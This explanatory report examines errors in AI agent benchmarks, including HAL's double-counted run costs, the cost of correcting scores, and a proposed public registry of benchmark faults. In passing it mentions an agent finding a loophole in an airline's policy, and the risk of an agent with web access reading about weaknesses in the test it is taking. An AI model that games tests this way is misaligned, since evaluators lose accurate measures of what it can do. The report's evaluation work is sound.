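Fixing the code doesn't change scores already calculated with the old version. A leaderboard can add notices next to its old figures, as HAL did, but the notices won't appear in other documents that quote those figures. For example, the HAL paper reports that o4-mini was about five times cheaper than GPT-5 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. HAL later found that it had double-counted the cost of many runs. If it doubled both models' costs, the ratio is still right, but if it doubled only one, the real ratio is about 2.5 or 10. Someone reading the paper would have no reason to suspect a problem, and couldn't tell from the paper which ratio is right even if they knew about it.

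Some scores are expensive to correct even when everyone agrees that they are wrong. If re-grading isn't enough, the evaluator has to run the agent again, and by then the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. Masters and colleagues add that the total cost of frontier evaluations has grown by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. They conclude that a run is effectively lost if researchers don't keep its records.

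It is also not clear whose job it is to make corrections. A company that announced a score when it released a model has little reason to revisit that score months later, especially if a correction would lower it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that careful analysis takes time and money, while skipping it has few consequences.

### What a central record would need

Kirgis and colleagues call for a public registry of each benchmark's known problems. They wrote in May 2026 that such findings were scattered across blog posts, papers and social media threads, which implies that no such registry existed then. The known records are partial: Inspect's changelog covers only Inspect, Inspect Evals' changelogs only its own tasks, and HAL's notices only HAL. Liu's findings alone are spread over a Hugging Face discussion page, two GitHub issues, a repository of scripts and a paper.

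One faulty component can affect many benchmarks, so a list of faults organised by benchmark would miss part of the problem. Each entry would need to include the component, the first and last faulty versions, the conditions under which the fault changes a score, the direction of the change, and whether re-grading is enough or the agent has to run again. Inspect's changelog entry for the `exact()` fault is incomplete by this standard because it omits the first faulty version.

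The registry would also depend on papers reporting the versions they used, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that they often don't. Without those details, readers could learn from the registry that a benchmark has known faults, but not whether a particular score is wrong.

Some entries would be disputed. For example, evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether the grader was wrong to fail Claude Opus 4.5 when it found a loophole in an airline's policy. The registry would therefore need to record the maintainers' response along with each report, and to separate reproduced faults from unchecked claims.

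Publishing faults is also risky, because an agent with web access could read about a weakness in the test it is taking. HAL addresses a related risk by encrypting its transcripts to keep scrapers from collecting the tasks, although anyone can decrypt them with a script on its website. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details from transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access. A registry could treat working exploits the same way, while still publishing the faulty component, the affected versions and the effect on scores.
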